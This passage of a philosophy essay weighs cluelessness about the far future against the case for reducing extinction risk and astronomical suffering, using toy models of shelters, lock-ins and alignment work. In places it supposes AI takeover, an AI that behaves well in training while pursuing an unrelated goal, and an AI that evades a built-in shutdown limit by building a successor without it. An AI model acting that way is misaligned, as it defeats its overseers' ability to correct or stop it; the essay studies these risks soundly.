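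MacAskill asked participants at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. The 16 who replied ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth out of nine options. The sample is tiny and may not be typical even of the people at the meeting. S-risks as such were not among the options, and respondents who care about the future's quality are not necessarily concerned about its worst outcomes. Current spending and work also differ from the respondents' priorities. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and work into AI safety as into preventing concentration of power.

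Several readers objected to MacAskill's treatment of extinction. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that an AI takeover would most likely kill everyone. Another reader asked whether the 1% figure allowed for mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might cause a catastrophe before anyone develops AGI. If extinction is much more likely than MacAskill thinks and no other species would replace us, the older priority of preventing extinction looks better.

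Hutchinson's more general reason for caution is that people have often tried to cause lasting change and failed, and the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. Extinction seems to be an exception because it is permanent. AI might make a dictator immortal, but it will also bring a great deal of new technology very quickly, and new technology has overturned many balances of power.

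Ben Millwood replied that preventing extinction has an astronomical benefit only if the danger later passes. If the risk were 20% in every century forever, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries. Removing the risk from this century alone would raise that to five. The usual reason for expecting humanity to become safe is that people will spread to other stars, where no single disaster can reach them all. But settlement might protect ideas and institutions in the same way, making the first settlers' values permanent too. Hutchinson was not sure of this, since faster ships might later overtake the first ones. She now gives risks that people would survive somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the fashion.

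## What is cluelessness, and what does it do to the case for reducing extinction risk?

Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. It threatens the case for reducing extinction risk because that case depends on what happens after people survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the future is good in expectation, and DiGiovanni doubts it. Someone who has read both may be unable to say who is right, or even how likely each is to be.

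### Effects that nobody can foresee

Almost every action has consequences that nobody can predict. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) uses the example of helping an old lady across the road, which can change who is later born. The actions of those people and their descendants will matter far more than one safe crossing.

The number of people whose existence depends on the crossing grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade with time. The good and bad effects partly cancel out, but the theory of random walks implies that the remainder tends to get larger as the number of effects increases. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, which is enough to swamp a benefit of one unit.

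Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on. She thinks this is harmless, because people can still compare expected values. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is exactly as plausible that walking on would. These possibilities change the expected value of each choice by the same amount, so only the benefit to the old lady affects the comparison. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

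Greaves's argument uses a form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. James Lenman objected that this principle is false, and it can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is a half. If they are ten named colours, including red, it is a tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Unlike lists of colours, stories about crossing the road come in exact pairs. She adds that the statistics behind medical trials usually start from a similar assumption, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, argues that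 her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

### Reasons on both sides

Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators mainly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving a child also affects population size, both directly and by changing how many children parents decide to have. Foreign money for health care may also make people less likely to demand health care from their own government.

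The case for thinking the world is overpopulated rests on different considerations from the case for thinking it is underpopulated, so nothing justifies giving the two cases equal weight.

The debate over reducing extinction risk has the same structure. Optimists rely on claims about what powerful people will want, pessimists rely on claims about side effects and digital minds, and there is no common scale for comparing these claims.

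### Beliefs without a single probability

In standard decision theory, a rational person assigns one probability to each possibility. Greaves explores a looser model, in which the evidence may not single out one probability function (a complete assignment of probabilities to the possibilities). A rational person then stays neutral among all the functions that the evidence supports equally well. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise credences. For example, someone might treat every probability of a good future between 40% and 90% as reasonable, without settling on one.

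Under the maximality rule, such a person counts one option as better than another only if every probability function in the set gives it a higher expected value. If the functions rank two options differently, neither is better, and a person choosing between the two may take either.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applied the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes bednets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that this saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the bednets, even though they seem the obvious choice.

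His reason is that the long-run effects of either donation matter far more than the immediate ones. Bednets may affect population growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and each of these could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. If the future could contain as many lives as Bostrom suggests, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in that risk would outweigh a child's life many times over. Nobody knows whether bednets would raise or lower the risk, so some reasonable probability functions will favour Make-A-Wish.

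Mogensen suspects that projects aimed directly at preventing extinction do no better under the rule, since nobody can observe whether attempts to shape the distant future succeed. He admits that he cannot prove that people's credences should be so widely spread, and appeals to intuition there. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that takes the long term seriously, supports those priorities and does not understate how uncertain everyone is.

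### A shelter and four futures

A small example shows how this affects the case for reducing extinction risk. Suppose there are four possible futures, with the values below. An optimist and a pessimist each estimate the probability of each future if humanity survives.

| Future | Value | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 90% | 40% |
| Empty lock-in, with nothing good or bad in it | 0 | 9% | 20% |
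| Lock-in full of suffering | −200 | 1% | 40% |
| Extinction | 0 | – | – |

A shelter would move one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival. For the optimist, survival is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 88, so the shelter raises expected value by 0.88. For the pessimist, survival is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −40, so the shelter lowers expected value by 0.40. Someone who cannot exclude either set of probabilities cannot say whether the shelter is good. The maximality rule permits them to build it or not.

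Whether the shelter does more good than harm depends on whether flourishing is more than twice as likely as the lock-in full of suffering. A better shelter would not resolve the disagreement, because one that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points would gain 8.8 or lose 4, depending on whose estimate of those likelihoods is used.

A small extra benefit would not settle the choice either, which makes cluelessness different from a tie. If the shelter also served as a hospital, and this was certainly worth 0.1, one result would still be positive (+0.98) and the other negative (−0.30). If building and not building had been exactly equal in value, the extra 0.1 would have made building the better option.

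Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, the fabled animal that starved because it had two equally good options and no reason to prefer either. Sensible people in that position simply pick one and feel no unease. Many people do feel uneasy when they are clueless, and the maximality rule does not explain why, since both options are permissible under it. A stricter rule would permit an option only if no function in the set ranked another higher, so it would forbid both building the shelter and not building it. Greaves finds a third view more promising, on which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. A person who wants to do what is permissible then has to act without a definite answer.

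### Why not use a best guess?

An obvious reply is that people should settle on a single best guess. If someone gives the optimist and the pessimist equal weight, the shelter's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.24, so they should build it. The same holds whenever the optimist gets more than about 31% of the weight.

Mogensen calls this the "Naïve Response", because it assumes that the evidence supports a precise number. If a person can say only that the optimist deserves between 20% and 60% of the weight, the expected result lies between −0.14 and +0.37, so they are clueless again.

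But there is a serious argument for having a single number, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone's probability for a certain claim ranges from 20% to 80%, and they know that they are about to be offered two bets:

- Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true.
- Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. Yet the expected value of each bet ranges from −$5 to +$10, so the maximality rule allows the person to refuse each in turn and end up with nothing. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

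Mogensen counts this as a drawback of the rule. He notes that calling the two refusals irrational requires giving up the principle that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. But he thinks the alternatives to the rule have drawbacks at least as bad. One alternative compares options by their lowest expected value, so its verdicts depend only on the most pessimistic estimate. In the shelter example, survival could be worth as little as −40, so this alternative would reject the shelter and anything else that made survival more likely.

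A commenter on the EA Forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* also defended precise probabilities, and observed that similar arguments would make people clueless about their own self-interest. This is a good reason to think that people can act sensibly on rough guesses, but it doesn't make the guess about the shelter any better supported. Someone who gives the optimist 40% of the weight should build the shelter and someone who gives 25% should not, and the evidence about the far future gives little reason to prefer either number.

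### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The shelter example is also too simple, because it assumes that someone has listed all the important outcomes. DiGiovanni questions this assumption in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a series of essays. By "unawareness" he means that people have thought of many of an action's possible consequences only vaguely or not at all. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might try to speed up the development of superintelligence because it could prevent other existential risks.

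A person who is uncertain about a coin toss knows both outcomes and what each is worth. Unawareness differs from this ordinary uncertainty because people can describe some futures only roughly and have not thought of others at all. "A lock-in full of suffering", for example, covers a great many different worlds, some of them far worse than others, and the value of −200 is a guess about their average.

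One response is that the unknown considerations should cancel out, as the dictators did in the road example. DiGiovanni replies that the symmetry disappears as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration. If the new consideration counts against a project, it is also some evidence about those still undiscovered. The strength of that evidence is unclear, and there is no reason to expect it to balance exactly.

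Another response, based on history, comes from Tomasik, who suggested that an altruist in 1800 who could not foresee the next two centuries would still have done well to promote peace and wisdom. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Those two centuries depended mostly on human biology and ordinary economics, whereas a future with superintelligence and space settlement might work very differently. The historical record also looks worse if one counts the animals in factory farms.

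One reader of the series compared the problem to rolling a die. A die can land in countless precise positions that nobody has imagined, yet anyone can give the probability of a six. DiGiovanni answered that a gambler cares only about the number on top, while an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being that will ever live. This distinction is fair, but people often make reasonable decisions about matters they understand only in outline, such as whether to go to war. DiGiovanni still needs to explain when an outline is too rough to guide a decision.

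He concludes that concern for the impartial good gives people no reason to prefer any strategy, including doing nothing, over another. People still have other moral reasons, such as honesty and care for those close to them, so he does not infer that they should do nothing.

### What if we know nothing about the future's value?

*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a simpler model to estimate how far ignorance about the future's value would change the case for reducing existential risk. Axiology is the study of what makes outcomes good or bad. Kruus distinguishes strong ignorance, in which people know nothing about the future's value thousands of years from now, from weak ignorance, in which they know so little that they should take their ignorance into account when making decisions.

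His evidence is the poor record of long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Well-known estimates of the future's value assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

Under strong ignorance, Kruus gives each good future the same probability as a bad future of the same size, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is still good, but only because it saves the people who would otherwise die.

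To see what this does to priorities, he adapts a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on health systems around the world, which they assumed would reduce the existential risk from biological disasters this century by 1% of its present level. The cost of saving one year of life is

*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the number of such catastrophes expected this century without the programme, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each, and *R* is 0.01. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *L* at 10^16, which includes future generations. Kruus counts only the eight billion people alive today and gives them 50 more years each. This reduces *L* to 4 × 10^11 and makes each life-year 25,000 times as expensive.

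GiveWell's top charities save a year of life for about $100. With the original figures, the health programme was cheaper than that on five of six estimates of the risk. Kruus reports that under strong ignorance it is more expensive than the charities on five of the six, often by a factor of more than ten. Even the one exception is hard to believe, because the formula now gives a cost of $62.50 divided by *N*, which is $100 or less only if people should expect a catastrophe of this kind at least once every 160 years or so.

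This finding depends on total ignorance about whether the future will be good. Kruus finds that if the chance of a good future rises from 50% to 50.1%, the health programme again beats the charities on most of the estimates. His model spreads the possible futures evenly between entirely good and entirely bad, so this change adds about 10^13 life-years of expected value, 25 times the remaining years of everyone now alive. Such a tiny change would not be enough if the future population were much smaller.

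Kruus's model shows how sensitive the case is, but it does not show that people who feel clueless should give to health charities. It treats ignorance as an exact 50% chance, as if each argument for optimism were matched by an equally strong one for pessimism. By Greaves's account, these arguments are a typical case of complex cluelessness. Suppose someone's probability of a good future ranges from 40% to 60%. In Kruus's model, the future's expected value then ranges from −10^15 to +10^15 life-years. The programme is either far better than the charities or very harmful, and the person cannot say which.

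The charities also do well in the model partly because it leaves out their long-run effects. If bednets slightly change the risk of extinction, and the future's value is not exactly zero, those effects could matter much more than the lives saved now. Kruus acknowledges that his estimates leave out indirect effects, including those on animals. He also notes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that the original calculation overstates the benefits of the health programme.

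### Could the survivors correct their course?

Even a pessimist might support the shelter if survivors could notice that things were going wrong and change direction. Suppose that in some of the cases that would have ended in a lock-in full of suffering, people act in time and the future flourishes instead. Let *c* be the share of such cases. With the pessimist's probabilities, survival is then worth

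−40 + 120*c*

and the shelter is good if *c* is more than a third.

But people who are clueless about the future will usually be clueless about *c* too. If *c* could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, survival is worth between −16 and +32 on the pessimist's probabilities. The ability to correct mistakes therefore helps only someone who has reason to think it will usually be used well.

### Is it absurd to be paralysed?

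Mogensen retells a story that a boy named Johann Kühberger rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, but hardly anyone would say that Kühberger should have stopped to consider the next century before jumping in. A theory that required rescuers to hesitate would seem absurd.

Greaves says that everyday decisions often have the structure of complex cluelessness. People choose a degree, accept a job or decide to have children when there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people live with this, and she regards constant paralysis over such choices as closer to an illness than to wisdom. She infers that either would-be altruists are also too uneasy, or her three conditions for complex cluelessness do not identify the real source of their unease.

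In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish between deciding by a rational procedure and choosing an option that is itself rational. They argue that clueless people can often decide rationally by using simple rules of thumb, and so avoid paralysis. This works well for the rescue, where "save a drowning child" is an excellent rule. This approach is less helpful to someone whose only reason for building a shelter is its effect on the next billion years, because there is no record of which rules work over such a period.

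The charge of absurdity is also partly mistaken. The maximality rule does not tell anyone to do nothing, because the effects of doing nothing are unknown too. Someone who feels a special duty to people alive today can build the shelter for their sake. But if they are clueless about the other effects, they cannot add those lives to an impartial total and claim to know that the total is positive. Eight billion people with 50 years left each have 4 × 10^11 life-years between them, which is a small fraction of the possible gains and losses in Kruus's model.

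### Side effects of reducing s-risks

Kruus argues that if the expected value of the future is zero or less, the only existential risks that remain astronomically important are those that threaten astronomical suffering (s-risks). He adds that these may be harder to reduce than other risks.

The four futures show why s-risk work has an advantage. Suppose a project moves one percentage point of probability from the lock-in full of suffering to the empty one. This raises expected value by 2, whichever probabilities one accepts. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore judge the project's intended effect without settling their disagreement about whether survival is good.

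If the project also raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, its expected value would fall by 0.88 on the optimist's probabilities and rise by 0.40 on the pessimist's, so the project would still be good. It would be more dangerous if the project made the suffering more likely. Research on bargaining between AI systems, for instance, is supposed to prevent threats, but it might also help a hostile system make them more effectively. Warnings about cruel uses of technology might inspire someone to try them.

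Each percentage point that moved from flourishing to the lock-in full of suffering would reduce the project's value by 3. If side effects of this kind could move up to one point in either direction, the project's total value could be anywhere from −1 to +5. Someone who could not narrow that range would be clueless about s-risk work too, even if they were certain that astronomical suffering was bad. Kruus uses the poor record of long-range forecasts to cast doubt on the value of survival, but that record is also a reason to doubt predictions about which projects will reduce suffering a million years from now.

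## Does reducing risks that belong to both categories escape cluelessness?

People who cannot say whether the future will be good on balance may still agree about some parts of it. Someone who wants humanity to flourish and someone who mainly wants less suffering both have a reason to prevent a permanent, miserable tyranny. Working on risks that are both existential risks and s-risks might therefore be a good choice for anyone clueless about the value of survival.

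### The argument step by step

The reasoning has three steps:

1. A lock-in full of suffering is very bad both for people who care mainly about humanity's potential and for people who care mainly about suffering.
2. Preventing one is therefore good, whether the expected value of the future is positive or negative.
3. People who are unsure of that value should therefore favour work against such lock-ins over work that only makes survival more likely.

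Writers on s-risks have defended something close to the first step. Sotala and Gloor call preventing s-risks "the common interest of many different value systems", and Gloor wrote in 2016 that people with many different values could support AI safety work aimed at the worst outcomes. These claims cover all s-risks, including those in futures that go well for nearly everyone. The case is stronger for risks that belong to both categories, because in those futures the rest has gone badly too.

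The second step usually appears as the weaker claim that reducing s-risks is good if nothing else changes. The third step is a reconstruction. Kruus comes closest to it, but his conclusion applies to people who put the future's expected value at zero or less, while the argument here is for people who can't settle on a value.

Not everyone accepts the first step, since some people do not care about suffering in software and a fanatic might approve of his victims' pain. But there is still broad agreement on it, so the more serious doubts concern the other two steps.

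### Where does the probability go?

The shelter example has four possible futures: flourishing (+100), an empty lock-in (0), a lock-in full of suffering (−200) and extinction (0). If a project makes the suffering lock-in one percentage point less likely, how much good it does depends on which future becomes more likely instead.

In the table, an "open future" is the usual mix of possibilities after survival, worth 88 to the optimist and −40 to the pessimist. The last column is for someone who counts every existential catastrophe as the same total loss, so extinction and both kinds of lock-in are worth zero.

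| Where the point goes | Optimist | Pessimist | All existential catastrophes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +3.00 | +3.00 | +1.00 |
| An open future | +2.88 | +1.60 | +0.90 or +0.40 |
| The empty lock-in | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| Extinction | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |

The argument works if the point goes to an open future. The pessimist expects an open future to be bad, but −40 is still much better than −200. No other probabilities could make the project harmful, because a mix of futures cannot be worse on average than the worst future in it. So even if someone has imprecise credences and doesn't know whether survival is good, the project's expected effect is positive or, at worst, zero under all their probability functions.

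If the point goes to extinction, the optimist and the pessimist both still gain 2.00, but the person in the last column gains nothing. Anyone who tries only to lower the total probability of existential catastrophe is acting as if a universe of torment were no worse than an empty one, because swapping one catastrophe for the other leaves that total unchanged. Few people would accept that view on reflection. So even when a risk belongs to both categories, the two camps agree fully only if the project also leaves humanity with a future.

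Most projects that prevent a terrible lock-in would also affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose one moves a point from the suffering lock-in to an open future and also moves *x* points from extinction to survival. The optimist gains 2.88 + 0.88*x*, and the pessimist gains

1.60 − 0.40*x*

which is positive as long as *x* is less than 4. The pessimist can therefore support work that prevents extinction, provided that it prevents at least one point of suffering lock-in for every four points of extinction.

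### Near misses

The projects above all make the suffering lock-in less likely. AI alignment work might make it more likely. Suppose that without this work, AI would take over and fill space with lifeless machinery, which is the empty lock-in. Alignment work turns these outcomes into flourishing, except that a share *q* of them become near misses full of suffering. On average, each outcome that the work changes is then worth

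100 × (1 − *q*) − 200 × *q* = 100 − 300*q*

instead of zero. The work helps only if *q* is below one third. If the suffering lock-in counts as −2,000 instead of −200, *q* has to be below about 4.8%. For someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority, any value of *q* above zero is too high.

This calculation does not use the optimist's or the pessimist's probabilities. Two people could agree on how likely each future is today and still disagree about alignment work, because they disagree about how often it would narrowly fail.

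Tomasik describes two kinds of near miss in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the one he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but a stray cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign, and the AI makes the world as bad as it can by that description. A more accurate description makes the result worse. A similar mistake happened in 2016, when a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to write that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

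In the other kind, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures turn out to have severe depression or schizophrenia. Their suffering would be far less intense than in SignFlip because the AI would not be trying to cause it. Tomasik considers this case perhaps slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

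He also shows how a very small chance of reversal could matter. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create if it tried. Giving AI a concern for suffering can then remove at most that millionth. If the concern has more than a one-in-a-million chance of turning into its opposite, it does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not draw a firm conclusion from it. Both numbers are guesses, and engineers could make a reversal much less likely by using error-correcting memory or having independent teams specify the AI's goals. But the asymmetry is real, because trying to minimise something already rare can achieve only a little, while a reversal could make it far more common.

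#### A curve with a peak

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, in which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0%, or at 100% if everyone then stops working. There would be no near misses if nobody did alignment research, because AI would then have goals unrelated to human values, or if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak the world is on.

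In a simple model, a good outcome requires developers to point the AI towards human values and then get the details right. Each step has an independent chance *a* of success, which rises with research. The result is an empty lock-in if the first step fails, and a near miss if only the second does.

| Chance *a* of each step | Near miss | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
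| 1/3 | 22% | 11% | −33 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 25% | −25 |
| 2/3 | 22% | 44% | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | +100 |

Near misses are most common when *a* is one half, but the expected value is lowest when *a* is one third. Between these values, more research causes more near misses but still does good on balance, because the chance of flourishing rises faster. Someone who counts only suffering would object to more research until *a* passed one half. Nobody knows the value of *a*, and real research does not improve both steps equally.

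Near misses, in which an AI ends up with nearly human values, might not be the worst alignment failures. Tomasik points out that such an AI might at least avoid creating minds in the most extreme agony, whereas the goals of an AI that only maximized paperclips would not rule this out. The nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and create less of it than a fully aligned AI would. He thinks people worried about near misses would probably do better to study how to avoid them than to try to change the total amount of alignment research.

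### Does AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?

Members of the EA Forum debated this question after a post by MichaelStJules (2021), *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* He worried that by preventing extinction, AI safety work could increase the suffering that humans cause and some of the suffering that AI causes, because in some of the futures where AI kills everyone, nobody would be left to suffer or to make threats against.

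In the longest reply, steve2152, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye, which scores very well, is an AI that tries to do what people want. Parts of the surrounding board have terrible scores, because an AI with roughly human goals has a concept of suffering and might create it. Missing the board scores zero, because an AI that wants only paperclips has no interest in minds. If developers were likely to miss the board entirely, improving their aim could be dangerous. But he thought they would hit it even without safety researchers, because every company wants its AI to do what the company intends, and obvious methods would be enough to hit the board. Better aim would then only bring the dart closer to the bullseye.

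In the two-step model, this means that the first step will succeed anyway. Every failure is then a near miss, and research on the second step can only make near misses rarer. This follows if the premise is true, but steve2152 acknowledged that his argument depends on the kind of AI he expects. A system that learned to behave well in training while pursuing some unrelated goal could still fail at the first step, even after a lot of careful work.

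MichaelStJules did not accept that there is a clear line between AIs whose goals are close to human values and AIs whose goals are far from them. He thought human values could shape an AI's goals to any degree, and that each step closer to those values might make the AI more interested in creating sentient beings, some of whom would suffer, or more vulnerable to threats from others. Successful alignment may not be entirely safe either. Leighton and Veldran argue that aligning AI with present values could preserve society's moral blind spots.

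The dartboard also assumes that a complete miss causes almost no suffering. Althaus and Gloor think otherwise, since an indifferent AI might create suffering workers or simulations because they were useful. Let *p* be the share of complete failures that end in a suffering lock-in. Without alignment work, each such failure is then worth −200*p* on average instead of zero, and the work helps if

*q* < (1 + 2*p*) / 3

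If *p* is zero, the threshold is one third, as before. If *p* is 25%, the work helps as long as fewer than half of its results are near misses. Someone who counts only suffering needs *q* to be smaller than *p*. So the more seriously one takes Althaus and Gloor's warning about indifferent AI, the less one should worry that alignment work will cause near misses.

#### Planning under deep uncertainty

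Some researchers try to teach AI systems human values in full. Another commenter, kokotajlod, agreed that this makes the worst outcomes more likely, but added that many other factors matter. steve2152 and MichaelStJules disagreed about what "AI safety" includes. steve2152 said that safety research also includes asking whether anyone should build such a system, and that it might conclude that limited AI with narrow tasks is safer. MichaelStJules replied that this question is hard to separate in practice from work on learning human values, since that work may help somebody build the riskier system whatever the researchers recommend.

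To show that thinking ahead is better than not thinking, steve2152 imagined two equally skilled teams about to play an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rules for an hour while the other watches television. The first team has had no feedback and might convince itself of a bad strategy, but anyone would still bet on it to win. The analogy is persuasive for a question such as how to stop a sign error, where nearly everyone wants the same result. It is less persuasive for published research that people with other aims can use, because the research helps them too.

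MichaelStJules answered that learning about sign errors had been useful but had also left him more clueless about nearly every intervention. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found most AI-related projects he examined "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Muehlhauser had mostly chosen to fund the development of knowledge and talent instead. steve2152 replied that he would expect more projects to risk serious harm in AI governance, where Muehlhauser mainly worked, than in technical research.

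By the end, they agreed that some safety research is harmless on every plausible view and some is not, but they disagreed about the proportions. In steve2152's view, a vague possibility of harm is no reason to abandon a project with a clear benefit, just as a firefighter does not stop to wonder what might happen if the wall gets wet. That is right, but near misses and threats are specific ways for a project to go wrong, so people have to weigh them against the benefits of each project.

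People could also combine projects. If *q* might be anything from zero to a half, alignment work that changes one percentage point of probability is worth between +1.00 and −0.50. Suppose people also fund a project that moves 0.3 points from the suffering lock-in to the empty one, which is worth +0.60. The two projects together are worth between +1.60 and +0.10, so the package is good over the whole range, although alignment work alone is not. However, the second project has to be reliable, or its uncertainty will add to the package's.

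### Comparing some interventions

The table puts rough numbers on five projects. Three of them (disaster shelters, global stability and AI safety) are examples from a note to Althaus and Gloor's article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The effect sizes are invented, so the signs are more informative than the totals.

| Project | Assumed effect | Optimist | Pessimist | A way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
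| Disaster shelters | One point from extinction to survival | +0.88 | −0.40 | The survivors rebuild with worse values |
| Global stability | The same, plus one point from suffering lock-in to an open future | +3.76 | +1.20 | Stability protects a bad regime |
| AI alignment | One point from empty lock-in to flourishing, but one in ten is a near miss | +0.70 | +0.70 | Near misses are more common than expected |
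| An AI that shuts down after 1,000 years | One point from suffering lock-in to extinction | +2.00 | +2.00 | The AI removes the limit |
| Keeping fanatics and malevolent people from power | One point from suffering lock-in to an open future | +2.88 | +1.60 | A government uses the safeguards against its opponents |

Shelters do worst because they don't improve the future that the survivors enter. Even the optimist would oppose them if rebuilding made the suffering lock-in more than half as likely as flourishing. Global stability does well only if we assume it makes terrible lock-ins less likely. A treaty that prevented war might do that, but it might also make a tyrant harder to overthrow.

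The example of an AI that shuts down comes from Daniel's 2017 talk. If an uncontrolled AI killed everyone and then shut down after 1,000 years, the shutdown would not prevent extinction, but it would prevent nearly all the suffering. If the AI would otherwise have caused suffering at a steady rate for a billion years, only a millionth of it would happen. The example shows that people can reduce a risk in the overlap without making an existential catastrophe any less likely. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, since an AI with plans extending beyond the 1,000 years would have a reason to build a successor without it.

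Keeping fanatics, sadists and other malevolent people from controlling powerful AI fits the overlap argument best. It directly reduces the risk of locking in suffering, does not require a full description of human values, and need not change the chance of extinction much. Whether it leads to an open future depends on who takes power instead. If AI lets whoever controls it rule permanently, excluding one fanatic only gives the position to somebody else. Limiting how much power anyone can take would therefore be more useful than testing rulers' character, though somebody would have to enforce the limits.

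### Knowing what to prevent, but not how

The figures in the table assume that each project does roughly what its supporters intend. The philosopher Simon Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfire. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which produce their effect only if many other details are exactly right, from insensitive causes, which produce it in a wide range of circumstances. Helping someone across the road is a sensitive cause of a particular child's birth decades later, whereas pressing a switch is a fairly insensitive cause of a lamp lighting up.

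Sensitive effects usually involve only simple cluelessness. Friederich thinks complex cluelessness typically arises when people have reason to believe an action will have important unforeseeable effects in a wide range of circumstances. Serious work on lock-in is meant to have important effects in a wide range of circumstances. For example, a world treaty on AI might reliably shape the next million years, but there are reasons to think it would prevent a tyranny and reasons to think it would create one.

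Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, apply this to lock-in. They allow that people may know whether a lock-in would be good or bad, because its effects would be so predictable, but people may still not know which actions make it more likely. Drawing on Friederich, they note that cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and so make a first strike more likely, and that research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. They add that people are unaware of many routes to lock-in, which makes the problem worse.

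This is a serious objection to the third step of the overlap argument. The first two steps are about outcomes, while the third recommends actions, and nothing in the argument connects the two. Still, the overlap removes one source of uncertainty. Someone trying to keep a sadist from permanent power mainly has to judge whether the attempt will work, not whether survival is good.

### Protective factors as proxies

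Nobody can predict the exact route to astronomical suffering, so some people who work on s-risks look for conditions that would make many routes less likely. Vinding, for example, suggests judging policies by "proxies for future suffering". Common suggestions include greater willingness to cooperate, more concern for suffering, safeguards against malevolent leaders, and AI systems that fail safely. DiGiovanni also mentions building future people's ability to prevent s-risks, which leaves some decisions to people who will know more.

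Proxies are easier to measure than effects a million years away, and many of them are worth having for other reasons. They may also reinforce one another. Suppose a suffering lock-in requires a malevolent ruler, a failure of international cooperation and public indifference to the victims, and that each has an independent 30% chance. The chance of all three is 2.7%. Reducing each chance to 20% lowers the combined chance to 0.8%, a cut of about 70%. Eliminating any one factor would be better still, but the first improvements are usually the easiest, so working on several factors at once makes sense.

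However, a proxy is useful only if it makes astronomical suffering less likely, and whether it does is the sort of thing people are clueless about. The best example is spreading concern for suffering, which seems obviously good but, as Tomasik points out, could make near misses worse. If most people came to care about insects and an AI then pursued the reverse of human values, it would torment insects too. Something similar already happens on a small scale when Buddhists who buy captive birds to free them create business for the hunters who catch them. Tomasik thinks that today, concern for animals presumably still reduces more suffering than it causes.

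Cooperation and safeguards against cruel leaders seem less likely to backfire, because they don't depend on how an AI interprets human values. Their historical record may be reason enough for someone who is only moderately uncertain to support them, but it will not persuade anyone who shares DiGiovanni's doubts about how much we can learn from the past two centuries.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, instead propose that people set aside, or "bracket", the effects about which they are clueless and decide based on the rest. They apply the idea to Mogensen's choice between funding bednets and granting a sick child's wish.

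In a slightly altered version of their example, a gift of bednets is worth 10 to one child, and a granted wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% after the wish, but anywhere between 10% and 80% after the bednets. The wish is then worth 6 in total, while the bednets are worth between −60 and +45. The donor is therefore clueless about which gift is better when everyone is counted, but only because of the effects on future generations. If those effects are left out, the bednets are better, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

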